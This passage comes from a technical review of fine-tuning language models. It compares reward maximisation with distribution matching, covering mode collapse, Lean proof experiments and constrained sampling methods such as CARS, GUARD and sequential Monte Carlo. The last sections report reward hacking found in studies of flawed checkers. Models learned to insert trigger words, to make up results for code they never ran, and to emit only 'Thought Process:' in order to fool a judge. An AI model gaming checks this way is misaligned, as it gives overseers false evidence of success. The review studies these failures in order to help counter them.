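GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, they pick out the outputs with rewards above a threshold and find the one, z, that the reference model considers most probable. Every output y above the threshold then receives the reward

r(z) + β log(a(z)/a(y))

The bonus exactly offsets the higher probability that the reference model gives z. In the five-output example with β at 0.455, output 2 keeps its reward of 1, output 3 gets 1.09 and output 1 gets 1.36. The target then gives each of these three outputs a probability of 30.7%.

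In the integer task, many MARA runs learned the correct format and still produced 1 and 2 about equally often. Changing the target distribution can therefore prevent collapse, even though the original target probably didn't put all its probability on one answer. This may be because an even split is harder to lose by accident during training than an uneven one.

The method is riskier in open-ended writing, because it also cancels the reference model's preference for fluent text among outputs above the threshold. GX-Chen and colleagues tried it on chat, where a reward model gives graded scores. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and counted the distinct kinds of answer among ten samples per prompt. The average was 4.01 for the original model, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after RLOO, a similar method. MARA reached 4.14 with the usual penalty and 4.62 with the forward one. The standard errors are about 0.25,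 so only the last figure suggests a real difference. MARA also scored highest on a second reward model not used in training. But all the trained models, including those trained with MARA, were less varied than the original on a measure based on the meaning of the answers.

The chat results are also a weak test of the reward-gap argument. A narrow target should reduce diversity most when scores are graded, but GRPO and RLOO hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, probably because the models had not come close to their targets. In a third experiment, on designing drug-like molecules, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules within 10,000 evaluations, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but its molecules were no more varied in overall structure.

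### From two divergences to a family

To find out whether the approximation matters, one can keep the target fixed and change only the divergence. The tools for this date from 2023, when Dongyoung Go and colleagues, including Korbak and Dymetman, extended the distributional policy gradient to f-divergences:

D(π, p) = Σₓ p(x) f(π(x)/p(x))

Here f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f give the forward KL, the reverse KL and many other measures. Training looks like ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward −f′(π(x)/p(x)), where f′ is the derivative of f. As with the distributional policy gradient, this is only a pseudo-reward, because it changes with the model.

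Kruszewski and colleagues use the α-divergences, a subfamily with a single adjustable number. Their pseudo-reward is

( (p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1 ) / (1 − α)

At α = 0, the method minimises the forward KL and is the original distributional policy gradient. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches the reverse KL. In practice, the method omits the division by 1 − α, which only rescales the updates. The table shows the formula's values without that division for the partly trained model used earlier to explain the distributional policy gradient. That model produces output 2 too often.

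| Output | Target | Current model | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.55 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.00 |
| 4 and 5, each | 0 | 0.10 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The rewards of the passing outputs differ widely at α = 0 but are practically the same at α = 0.999, so at the higher value the method amounts to plain reward maximisation with a pass-or-fail score.

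Kruszewski and colleagues also prove that the α-divergence from a filtered distribution splits into two parts. One depends on how much probability the model gives to failing outputs, and the other on how it divides probability among passing ones. Near α = 1 the first part dominates. In their example, the target gives each of two passing outputs 50%. An untrained model gives about equal probability to these two outputs and a failing one, while a second model passes 90% of the time but almost always produces the same output. The untrained model is closer to the target at α = 0 (a divergence of 0.42 against 1.67), but the repetitive one is closer at α = 0.9 (1.78 against 3.47).

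### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on formal proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each proof automatically. They started with the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT and used 10,000 solvable problems, reserving 200 for testing. Each run had 200 training steps with 512 attempted proofs per step. The reward was 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise. They measured accuracy by pass@1 and coverage by pass@256.

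| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.75 | 64.8% | 86.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty was far better on the first attempt, but the original model overtook it by 16 attempts. After GRPO training, many problems that the original model had solved only some of the time became easy, while others became unsolvable within 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable. Kruszewski and colleagues also counted the tactics, or proof steps, in each model's attempts. The entropy of the tactics was 2.81 for the original model, 2.65 at α = 0.25 and 1.57 at α = 0.999. On one problem they examined closely,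 GRPO produced 16 identical proofs.

All the α runs had the same target, the filtered distribution, so a different target cannot explain why coverage fell by seven points between α = 0.25 and α = 0.999. Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that diversity loss comes from the divergence, not the target. For pass-or-fail rewards, the following argument supports them. On every problem that the reference model solves only sometimes, the tilted distribution has a higher pass rate than the reference model, and therefore a higher pass@k for every k. GRPO without a penalty has no unique target, but every distribution that maximises its reward always passes. A model that solves fewer problems after training than before has therefore failed to reach any of these distributions, at least on the problems it no longer solves. Since the test problems were new to the models, some of the loss may be a failure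 to generalise.

The evidence that a lower α is better than other ways of preserving coverage is weaker. The best α run solved only three more of the 200 test problems than GRPO with a penalty, a difference of 1.5 percentage points, and its pass@1 was 1.3 points higher. Both runs may simply have stayed closer to the original model than unpenalised GRPO did. Stopping unpenalised GRPO once its pass@1 reaches 62% and measuring its coverage at that point would help test this.

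The penalised run also shows that these models can be far from their targets. At β = 0.1, a problem that the original model solves once in 256 attempts has a pass rate of 98.9% under the target, the tilted distribution. The target's pass@1 on the test set would thus be about 86%, compared with 60.7% for the trained model.

A low α can also make training unstable, because the ratio p(x)/π(x) can become very large when the model rarely produces an output that the target contains. For α of about 0.5 or less, Kruszewski and colleagues had to clip the pseudo-reward at 10 to keep training stable. They preferred clipping to Khalifa and colleagues' separate proposal model, which would have meant keeping another copy in memory. Estimating the constant Z, which here is the reference model's pass rate on each problem, was less difficult, and using 128 samples instead of 4 gave no clear benefit.

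### When the model can choose a strategy but not avoid its errors

The two explanations overlap, because a model's limitations can turn a pass-or-fail reward into a graded one. Suppose a model solves half its problems by algebra, with a 70% success rate, and half by geometry, with a 69% success rate. The tilted distribution drops nearly all the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in proportion, so its odds of algebra to geometry are about 70 to 69. But suppose training can change only how often the model uses each method, not how reliable each method is. Each method then has a fixed average reward, 0.70 or 0.69, and the best the model can do at β = 0.001 is to prefer algebra by about 22,000 to 1, so it almost never uses geometry, as if the target itself had been narrow.

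Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version of this. They define a strategy as a group of outputs that training tends to reinforce or suppress together, and find that these groups roughly match recognisable solution methods. If each strategy's average reward is fixed and the gap between the best and second-best is large enough relative to β, almost all the probability goes to the best one, under either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy eventually dropped sharply under GRPO with either penalty, as it did without one. The fixed-reward assumption is an idealisation, since training can also make each strategy more reliable and so close the gap.

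The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with several solution methods for each problem and adds a term that balances progress between them. It improved results by up to 13.4 percentage points. This supports preserving strategies during training, but it does not show whether the target or its approximation caused the loss of diversity, because the method changes both the prompts and the objective.

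*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the reverse KL, but in its derivation the cause is the target. The paper treats GRPO as the limit of a method with an entropy bonus, and notes that the target shrinks to the single highest-scoring output as the bonus disappears. A model that always gives that output would minimise the forward KL from this target as well as the reverse KL.

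Their method, DMPO, samples a group of answers and computes a target distribution over the group, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/temperature). It then adds a term to GRPO's loss that penalises the squared difference between this target and the model's own distribution over the group. Li and colleagues motivate it as an approximation to forward KL training, and chose squared error because it is more stable. To avoid favouring short answers, they compute the model's distribution from the average log-probability per token instead of the probability of the whole answer. For example, if two answers of 500 tokens have averages of −0.3 and −0.5, the model's odds between them are e¹⁰⁰ to 1, but DMPO treats them as 1.2 to 1. A close match on this measure is therefore weak evidence of how often the model produces each answer.

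On a set of hard optimisation puzzles, scored by how close each solution is to the best known one, DMPO reached 43.9% and GRPO 40.1%. On versions with images, they scored 43.1% and 38.4%. The gains are useful, but DMPO changes both the target and the measure of distance from it, so we cannot tell from these results which change helped.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training, so that the model first learns to cover the target and later concentrates on accuracy, but they leave this experiment for future work. If the model ended up more varied than one trained at a high α throughout, the path of training would be partly responsible for the lost diversity. If coverage were the same, the more likely cause would be that the best solution the network can represent at high α is itself less varied. The model would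 need to train at high α for long enough to settle, since otherwise it might stay varied only because it spent less time there.

The schedule keeps the filtered distribution as the target, so it cannot test whether the target is too narrow. A task with few answers, such as choosing between 1 and 2, would allow a direct test. If the reference model chooses 1 in 70% of its valid answers and both answers earn the same reward, the target probability of 1 is also 70%, and a trained model that always answers 1 does not match the target. If 1 earned 0.01 more than 2, the target probability of 1 at β = 0.001 would be above 99.99%, and always answering 1 would match the target almost exactly.

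If the model missed a 70% target, researchers could train a second copy on filtered samples from the reference model. If this copy learned the 70/30 split, that would show the network can represent it. They could then continue training the copy with the penalised reward. If it kept the split, the original failure would have come from the path training took. If it drifted to a single answer, the more likely cause would be noisy updates that the penalty is too weak to correct.

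## Can a constraint be made to hold on every output?

Developers can guarantee that every released output passes a check by running the check on each output and releasing only those that pass. Training alone has not achieved this. In Khalifa and colleagues' hybrid tests, between 7% and 25% of the biographies were still not about the required profession. In Kruszewski and colleagues' Lean experiment, even the model with the highest pass rate failed on 28% of its first attempts.

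### Why training leaves violations

Because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability, fine-tuning can't eliminate any output that the reference model could produce, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. Small probabilities also add up over a long text, so if a banned word has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing at each step, about 1% of 1,000-token outputs contain it.

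Training on filtered samples is a particularly weak way to teach a model to avoid a word. These samples contain no examples of what to avoid, so Kim, Thonet and colleagues expect a developer to need a huge number of them. Requiring a word is easier, because every filtered sample shows the model where the word can go.

Forward KL also penalises failing outputs only lightly. If a model fails with probability ε but keeps the passing outputs in the right proportions, its forward KL from the filtered distribution is log(1/(1 − ε)), or 0.105 for a 10% failure rate and 0.010 for 1%. In the five-output example, a model that never fails but produces output 1 only 0.1% of the time, instead of 20%, has a divergence of 0.88. A model with the right proportions would have to fail 59% of the time to reach the same divergence. Minimising forward KL thus does much more to keep rare passing outputs than to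 remove the last failures.

On the Lean problems, reward maximisation using GRPO without a penalty passed more often on the first attempt than distribution matching at a low α, but solved fewer problems within 256 attempts. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their distribution-matching method follows the verifier less strictly. They consider this harmless for theorem proving but potentially more worrying when developers want a model to follow behavioural policies.

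### Filtered distributions that no model can match

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves, under a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, that for some sets of strings, a program can quickly check whether a string belongs, but no standard language model gives positive probability to exactly the strings in the set. More training data or computation does not remove this limit, and neither does a bigger model, unless the number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the string.

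Kim, Thonet and colleagues adapt the argument to filtered distributions. They assume that P ≠ NP, which implies that some puzzles have solutions that are quick to check but no quick general method for finding them. Their reference model writes a logical formula followed by a value, 0 or 1, for each variable. An output passes if the values make the formula true. For example, with the formula

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)

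the values 1, 1, 0 pass and the values 0, 1, 0 fail. The filtered distribution contains only formulas that have a solution. If a language model matched it, anyone could enter a formula and compute whether the model gives it a probability above zero. That would be a quick test of whether the formula has a solution, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem shows that developers cannot always get both a perfect pass rate and the full variety of passing outputs. A perfect pass rate alone is still possible, since a model could repeat one solved formula forever. The theorem is a worst-case result. Kim, Thonet and colleagues doubt that a language model can exactly match the filtered distribution even for a ban on one word, but they have no proof. But Pachet and Roy note that if each token depends only on the one before it, exact sampling is possible for several common kinds of constraint,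 including fixed lengths and endings.

Lin and colleagues say one can escape the limit by giving up a compact set of parameters, quick scoring of a given string, or quick sampling. Using the formula for the filtered distribution means giving up quick sampling, so drawing outputs in the right proportions takes extra computation each time the model runs.

### Drawing until an output passes

The simplest method is rejection sampling. For a pass-or-fail check, this means sampling from the reference model until an output passes. Discarding the failures does not change the relative probabilities of the passing outputs, so the results follow the filtered distribution exactly.

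If the pass rate is A, rejection sampling takes 1/A draws per output on average, which is about 14 at a pass rate of 7.4% and 12,500 at 0.008%. The filtered distribution's KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/A), so rejection sampling needs few draws when the constraint requires only a small change. A model that already obeys a rule 99% of the time needs 1.01 draws per output on average. The number of draws varies, and at a pass rate of 7.4%, about one output in twenty takes more than 39.

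### Blocking invalid tokens

Blocking takes much less computation. At each step, the software removes every token after which the output could no longer satisfy the constraint, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This works well for programming languages and data formats, where the software can quickly work out from a grammar which tokens may come next.

However, blocking distorts the distribution, as in the earlier example of rhyming lines. For a more extreme case, suppose a model starts with token A or token B equally often, and would produce a valid output 1% of the time after A and 99% after B. Blocking leaves A and B at 50% each because both can lead to a valid output. In the filtered distribution, A has 1% and B has 99%, so blocking makes outputs that start with A fifty times too common.

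The same thing happens with ordinary text. Kim, Thonet and colleagues give the example of banning the word "malaria". Filtering out texts that contain the word makes the opening "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less common, whereas blocking the word keeps the opening as common as before and forces a different ending. They also describe requiring a word by preventing the text from ending until the word appears. An experiment confirmed that this approximates the filtered distribution poorly.

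### Remembering dead ends

Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, reduce the number of wasted draws without distorting the distribution. Their method, CARS, stores the dead ends it has found, which are prefixes that cannot lead to a valid output. Let p(u) be the probability that the reference model, continuing from the prefix u, avoids all the stored dead ends. CARS then draws the next token t with probability

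a(t | u) × p(ut) / p(u)

CARS starts with no known dead ends, so p is 1 everywhere and it samples from the reference model. In the example with A and B, once CARS has stored every dead end, p is 0.01 after A, 0.99 after B and 0.5 at the start. The probability of starting with A is then 0.5 × 0.01/0.5 = 1%, as in the filtered distribution. Blocking redistributes lost probability only among the tokens at the current step, whereas CARS also adjusts the probabilities of earlier choices.

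CARS still rejects every output that violates the constraint, so the outputs it accepts are exact from the first one, even before it has found most dead ends. Its acceptance rate can only rise as it stores more dead ends.

Adaptive rejection sampling, an older method, rules out only the prefix where a sample first broke the grammar. CARS also rules out every other token that the grammar forbids at each position up to that point. Parys and colleagues give the example of a grammar for sums such as 1+0+1. If the model writes 0++, the older method removes 9% of the probability and CARS removes 64%.

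The table compares the methods on two tasks, both using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first, the model had to write 100 different molecules from a given chemical class. In the second, it translated 1,034 questions into SQL, a language for querying databases.

| Method | Samples for 100 molecules | Samples per SQL query | Correct SQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 793 | 2.06 | 57.6% |
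| Adaptive rejection sampling | 220 | 1.39 | 57.4% |
| CARS | 183 | 1.11 | 57.8% |
| Blocking | 100 | 1.00 | 52.5% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 10.00 | 56.7% |

The first three methods sample from the same distribution, so the small differences in their accuracy are noise. Blocking lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, although every query it produced was grammatical. In the last row, the number of parallel attempts was fixed at ten per output, so the result does not show that sequential Monte Carlo needs ten.

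CARS also helped with fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it many varied inputs. CARS produced 100 valid XML files in 440 attempts, while neither plain nor adaptive rejection sampling produced that many within the limit of 2,000. Tests that started from the CARS files ran about 7,985 lines of the program's code, compared with 7,115 for files from blocking.

The savings depend on finding dead ends early. If a constraint requires a certain word at position 20, each failed draw rules out only one of a vast number of openings. On one SQL fuzzing task, no exact method produced 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts. If a sentiment classifier judges only the finished text, CARS can store almost nothing except whole outputs and would do little better than plain rejection. The stored dead ends also apply to only one prompt, so CARS is most useful when a developer wants many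 outputs from the same prompt.

### Looking ahead with sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo, the technique behind Agentic Monte Carlo, develops several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. For text, developers can combine it with a learned estimate ψ(u), called a twist, of the average score that completions of the prefix u will earn. With a pass-or-fail check, this is the probability of passing. Each step has three parts:

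1. Extend every particle by one token t, with probability proportional to a(t | u) ψ(ut).
2. Give every particle the weight Σₜ a(t | u) ψ(ut) / ψ(u), which corrects for inconsistencies between successive estimates.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the current one, with replacement, in proportion to the weights.

If the estimates are perfect, every weight is 1 and each particle is an exact draw from the target. In the earlier example, a perfect twist is 0.01 after A and 0.99 after B, which immediately gives the right proportions.

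With imperfect estimates, the proportions are right only in the limit of many particles. Suppose the software uses blocking instead of a twist, and the second token settles whether the output is valid. A particle that starts with A then gets a weight of 0.01, and one that starts with B gets 0.99. If the software picks its final output from two particles, that output starts with A 25.5% of the time, mainly because both particles start with A a quarter of the time. With ten particles the figure is 1.4%, close to the correct 1%. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calls such weighted estimates "consistent (but biased)" for this reason. Every output is valid even with two particles, so the number of particles affects only how closely the outputs follow the filtered distribution.

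Learning a good twist is hard when successes are rare. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) tested this on a small model that writes children's stories. The target multiplied each story's probability by the tenth power of a classifier's toxicity score, so that toxic stories became common. Rejection sampling accepted only 0.06% of the model's stories. Kim, Nam and Lee therefore trained the story model on the outputs of sequential Monte Carlo, learned a new twist for the improved model, and repeated the process. They adjusted the importance weights to keep the original target.

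After two rounds, the stories were closer to the target in toxicity and variety, and better than those of models fine-tuned with DPO or GRPO. But the KL divergence of the target from the distribution that proposes tokens fell only from 7.97 to 7.02. Because no score exceeds 1, the acceptance rate of 0.0006 implies that the KL divergence of the target from the original story model was at most log(1/0.0006) = 7.4. If these figures are accurate, the first twist made the proposals worse than using no twist, and most of the improvement came from weighting and resampling.

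Computing a twist at every token also takes time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that using the twist to choose tokens requires two forward passes through a network per token. Using it only for resampling avoids this but limits what the method can achieve.

Looking ahead takes less computation for constraints that a simple automaton can check, such as the presence of certain words. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) approximate the language model's possible continuations with a hidden Markov model, using the language model's summary of the text so far. The hidden Markov model is much simpler, so software can calculate its exact probability of meeting the constraint. In their tests, every output satisfied the word constraints, and generation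 took only 14% longer. The constraint holds because the automaton identifies with certainty the options that make it impossible to meet, even though the probabilities of the remaining options are approximate.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) uses this kind of look-ahead inside sequential Monte Carlo, so that resampling can correct the approximation. The method came closer to the target than proposals based on blocking did, with far fewer particles, and it guarantees a valid output within any given length limit.

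### Training first, then rejecting

GUARD, the method of Kim, Thonet and colleagues, combines training with rejection sampling. Developers train a model to approximate the filtered distribution, then draw from the trained model until an output passes. If p is the filtered distribution, π the trained model, π′ the distribution of its passing outputs and A′ its pass rate, then

KL(p‖π) = KL(p‖π′) + log(1/A′)

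The left side is the forward KL that the distributional policy gradient minimises. The right side contains the remaining distortion and the logarithm of the average number of draws. Since neither term can be negative, reducing the forward KL lowers the upper limit on both.

Suppose training on the five-output example produces the probabilities 0.15, 0.45, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05. The model passes 90% of the time, and its forward KL of 0.113 splits into 0.105 for the extra draws and 0.008 for distortion. Rejecting the two failing outputs leaves the other three with probabilities of 0.167, 0.5 and 0.333, instead of the ideal 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

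Rejection makes the leniency of forward KL much less of a problem, because it removes failing outputs with some extra draws. But it can't restore passing outputs that the model has stopped producing. If a model always writes output 2, it never needs a second draw, so rejection can't bring back outputs 1 and 3.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues tested GUARD on two constraints. In one, Gemma-2B had to include the word "amazing" in a text of 30 tokens. In the other, GPT-2 had to end a story with a very positive sentence after a negative opening. They compared GUARD with prompting the original model to meet the constraint and rejecting the outputs that failed. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the outputs share, so lower scores mean more variety.

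| | "Amazing" | Positive ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of the original model | 0.23% | 0.5% |
| Pass rate after GUARD's training | 41.6% | 30.6% |
| Average draws per output, before and after | 435 and 2.4 | 200 and 3.3 |
| Self-BLEU for word pairs, exact filtered samples | 0.315 | 0.744 |
| Self-BLEU for word pairs, GUARD | 0.342 | 0.753 |
| Self-BLEU for word pairs, prompting and rejection | 0.438 | 0.827 |

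GUARD's outputs were nearly as varied as exact samples. Prompting also raised the pass rate but changed the texts more. In prompted outputs, "amazing" tended to appear near the beginning, whereas in exact samples it was spread fairly evenly.

Prompting still helped training get past its slow early stage when the property was rare. Kim, Thonet and colleagues first fine-tuned on passing outputs from the prompted model, then used the distributional policy gradient to correct the distortion. Training for "amazing" used 800,000 sampled texts. Each later output saves about 433 draws compared with plain rejection, so training reduces the total number of draws only after roughly 1,850 outputs. For a few hundred outputs, plain rejection would need fewer draws and be exact.

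### Training with a reward inside a grammar

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) combines blocking with reward maximisation. It shows how blocking can go wrong with an example in which the model would most likely write "great" or "huge", but the grammar forbids both. Picking the most probable permitted token gives "real", which leads to "real disaster" when "major success" would have been correct.

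GrammarRL uses blocking during training, so every sampled output is valid and the reward only has to distinguish good valid outputs from bad ones. The reward needs no correct answers and gives equal weight to two scores from the frozen reference model: how probable the output is given the input, and how probable the input is given the output. The second score discourages outputs that would fit almost any input. Training also includes a KL penalty. After training, the model generates each answer once, still with blocking.

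The tasks were translating English into glosses (written labels for signs in a sign language), finding names in news text, and classifying scientific abstracts. The table gives scores out of 100 for a Llama model with one billion parameters.

| Method | Generation cost | Sign glosses | Names | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 10× | 30.2 | 51.1 | 44.2 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 10× | 23.6 | 57.8 | not reported |
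| GrammarRL | 1× | 55.4 | 57.7 | 40.0 |

GrammarRL did far better than sequential Monte Carlo on glosses, equally well on names, and worse on abstracts. Weighting the two parts of the reward differently raised its score on names to 62.1, but Tuccio and colleagues chose those weights using the same test data. With an 8-billion-parameter model, GrammarRL scored 78.7 on names, while the same model without that training scored 85.7 using beam search. Beam search keeps several candidate outputs at each step and returns the most probable.

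These results support reward maximisation when a user wants one correct answer. They don't show that GrammarRL follows the filtered distribution better, because the tests measured only the quality of a single answer. On glosses, sequential Monte Carlo did worse than picking the most probable permitted token, so getting closer to its target may not have helped. A developer who changes the grammar has to retrain the GrammarRL model, whereas the sampling methods can use the new grammar immediately.

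Tuccio and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by using the trained model to propose outputs for a sampling method. As with GUARD, however, sampling could not restore valid outputs that training had removed.

### The price of a guarantee

Every guarantee requires a check while the model is running. A grammar can check each token as the model writes it, but a classifier that needs the complete text has to run on every draw. The "amazing" constraint takes 2.4 checks per output with GUARD and 435 with plain rejection. A text search takes almost no compute, but a large language model used as the detector could take more than the generation itself. A chatbot that must wait for a check of the complete text also can't show users its answer as it writes.

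Rejection sampling can take any number of draws, so a practical system needs a rule for when to stop. With a limit of 20 draws, the original model would fail to produce a text containing "amazing" in 95% of attempts, and the GUARD model in about 2 of every 100,000. When the limit is reached, the system can return nothing or a prepared answer that meets the constraint. Either way, no invalid output reaches the user, but returning the prepared answer makes it more common than it is in the filtered distribution, especially on prompts where the model rarely meets the constraint.

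Even exact sampling enforces only what the detector measures, so it does nothing to stop bad outputs that the detector wrongly passes.

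## What happens when the detector or the reference model is wrong?

A false pass is an output that breaks the rule but that the detector accepts. The filtered distribution contains every output the detector accepts, in the same proportions as the reference model, so Bayes' rule gives the share of false passes. Suppose 10% of the reference model's outputs comply, and the detector accepts all of them plus 2% of the rest. False passes are then 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of all outputs and 0.018/0.118 ≈ 15% of the accepted ones.

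| Reference outputs that comply | Bad outputs that slip through | Accepted outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 2% | 15% |
| 1% | 2% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 91% |

The detector in the last row rejects 99% of bad outputs, but nine in ten of the outputs it accepts are still bad because good ones are so rare. The same model and detector could be near the top of the table on an easy prompt and near the bottom on a hard one. With a pass-or-fail reward, a KL penalty does not change the share of accepted outputs that are bad, because every tilted distribution keeps the accepted outputs in their original proportions.

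Real detectors can be much worse than these. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of detector errors in reinforcement learning. In one, a language model that judged answers to competition mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If the reference model answered a question correctly 10% of the time, 78% of the answers that such a judge accepted would be wrong.

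### When every accepted output scores the same

A model that maximises a pass-or-fail score earns the full reward for any mixture of accepted outputs, so if the detector accepts some bad outputs, anywhere from none to all of what the model produces may be bad. Suppose the detector in the five-output example is wrong about one of the three outputs it passes. The table shows the share of accepted outputs that are bad. Its second row uses the model from the earlier calculation that drifted towards output 2 as training raised its pass rate to 99%.

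| Model | If output 1 is the false pass | If output 2 is the false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered distribution | 20% | 44% |
| Reward maximisation in small steps | 4% | 79% |
| Always output 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Always output 2 | 0% | 100% |

Reward maximisation does better than filtering here if the most common accepted output is good, and worse if it is a false pass. The advantage of filtering is that a developer can predict the result. If people check a few hundred accepted outputs from the reference model, the share of bad ones is an estimate of the share after filtering.

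The prediction is exact only when the sampling is exact. In the earlier GUARD example, output 2 made up 50% of the released outputs instead of 44%. Some false passes, such as an empty answer, are also easier for a network to learn than varied good answers, so an imperfectly trained network may produce them too often.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

So far we have assumed that the detector always gives the same verdict on the same output. If its errors are instead random, so that a second check could give a different verdict, reward maximisation now does better than filtering. Suppose the detector accepts good outputs 90% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, so their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.2. The average reward is then highest when every output is good, whereas filtering still lets through some bad outputs, in the proportion given by Bayes' rule.

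*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO when the detector makes random errors. The result depends on the detector's margin, which is the share of good outputs it accepts minus the share of bad outputs it accepts. Training shrinks the proportion of bad outputs towards zero if the margin is positive, and increases it until they dominate if the margin is negative.

Random detector errors do more harm when there is a KL penalty. They reduce the average reward gap between good and bad outputs from 1 to the margin, which has the same effect as dividing β by the margin. In the five-output example with β at 0.455, a margin of 0.5 lowers the share of good outputs at the optimum from 90% to 75%.

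In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the detector's two error rates to correct GRPO's updates. The correction improved reasoning under artificial and real detector errors. But the rates are averages, so they don't identify which mistakes a model could learn to exploit.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such mistakes by adding errors to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained small Qwen and OLMo models with DAPO, whose standard form has no KL penalty. Random errors mostly just slowed learning. In other runs, the checker also accepted any answer containing a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model put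 the word at the start and then reasoned normally. With "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the result.

The damage depended mainly on how often the untrained model used the trigger and whether answers with the trigger were more or less accurate than average, and the overall error rate predicted it poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start.

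Filtering would probably have limited the harm from "python". Both models began with an accuracy of about 20%. If another 10% of their answers were wrong but contained the word, filtering would keep 30% of the answers and raise accuracy to about 67%. This estimate depends on the assumed 10%, because Egashira and colleagues did not test distribution matching.

Another experiment used a checker that rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy eventually recovered. Filtering with this checker would also exclude English answers, so wrongly rejecting good outputs narrows what the model writes under either objective.

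Reward maximisation does not always increase the share of false passes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on short Python tasks without a KL penalty. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred stricter ones. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower than with the stricter tests. The share of false passes did not grow over 400 steps, and untrained models already produced the same wrong programs. Zhang judged about 48% of the false passes to be wrong code and the rest to be artefacts of the tests.

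This outcome is closer to the fixed share of the filtered distribution than to either extreme. The wrong programs differed from task to task, so the model had no single trick to learn, and the runs were short. Language-model judges can be easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a judge that accepted stock openings. After the run, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

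### Optimising a flawed graded score

With graded scores, even the ideal tilted distribution changes the share of bad outputs. When the penalty is weak, a score advantage of 0.01 can make one output 22,000 times as probable as another, as calculated earlier. Errors of this size are hard to avoid in a reward model that learns from human judgements. Korbak and colleagues note that annotators agreed only 68% of the time in one well-known study and 72% in another.

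Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise such a score too far. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and supplied the "true" score. They trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, on its verdicts and used these as the reward. If d is the square root of KL(π‖a), the true score rose and then fell:

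best-of-n sampling: gain = d(g − hd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(g − h log d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The constants g and h differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = g/2h and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Training the reward model on more comparisons gave higher true scores and less over-optimisation.

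Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given divergence, so its effect resembled early stopping. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

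More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simple model in which the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

true gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

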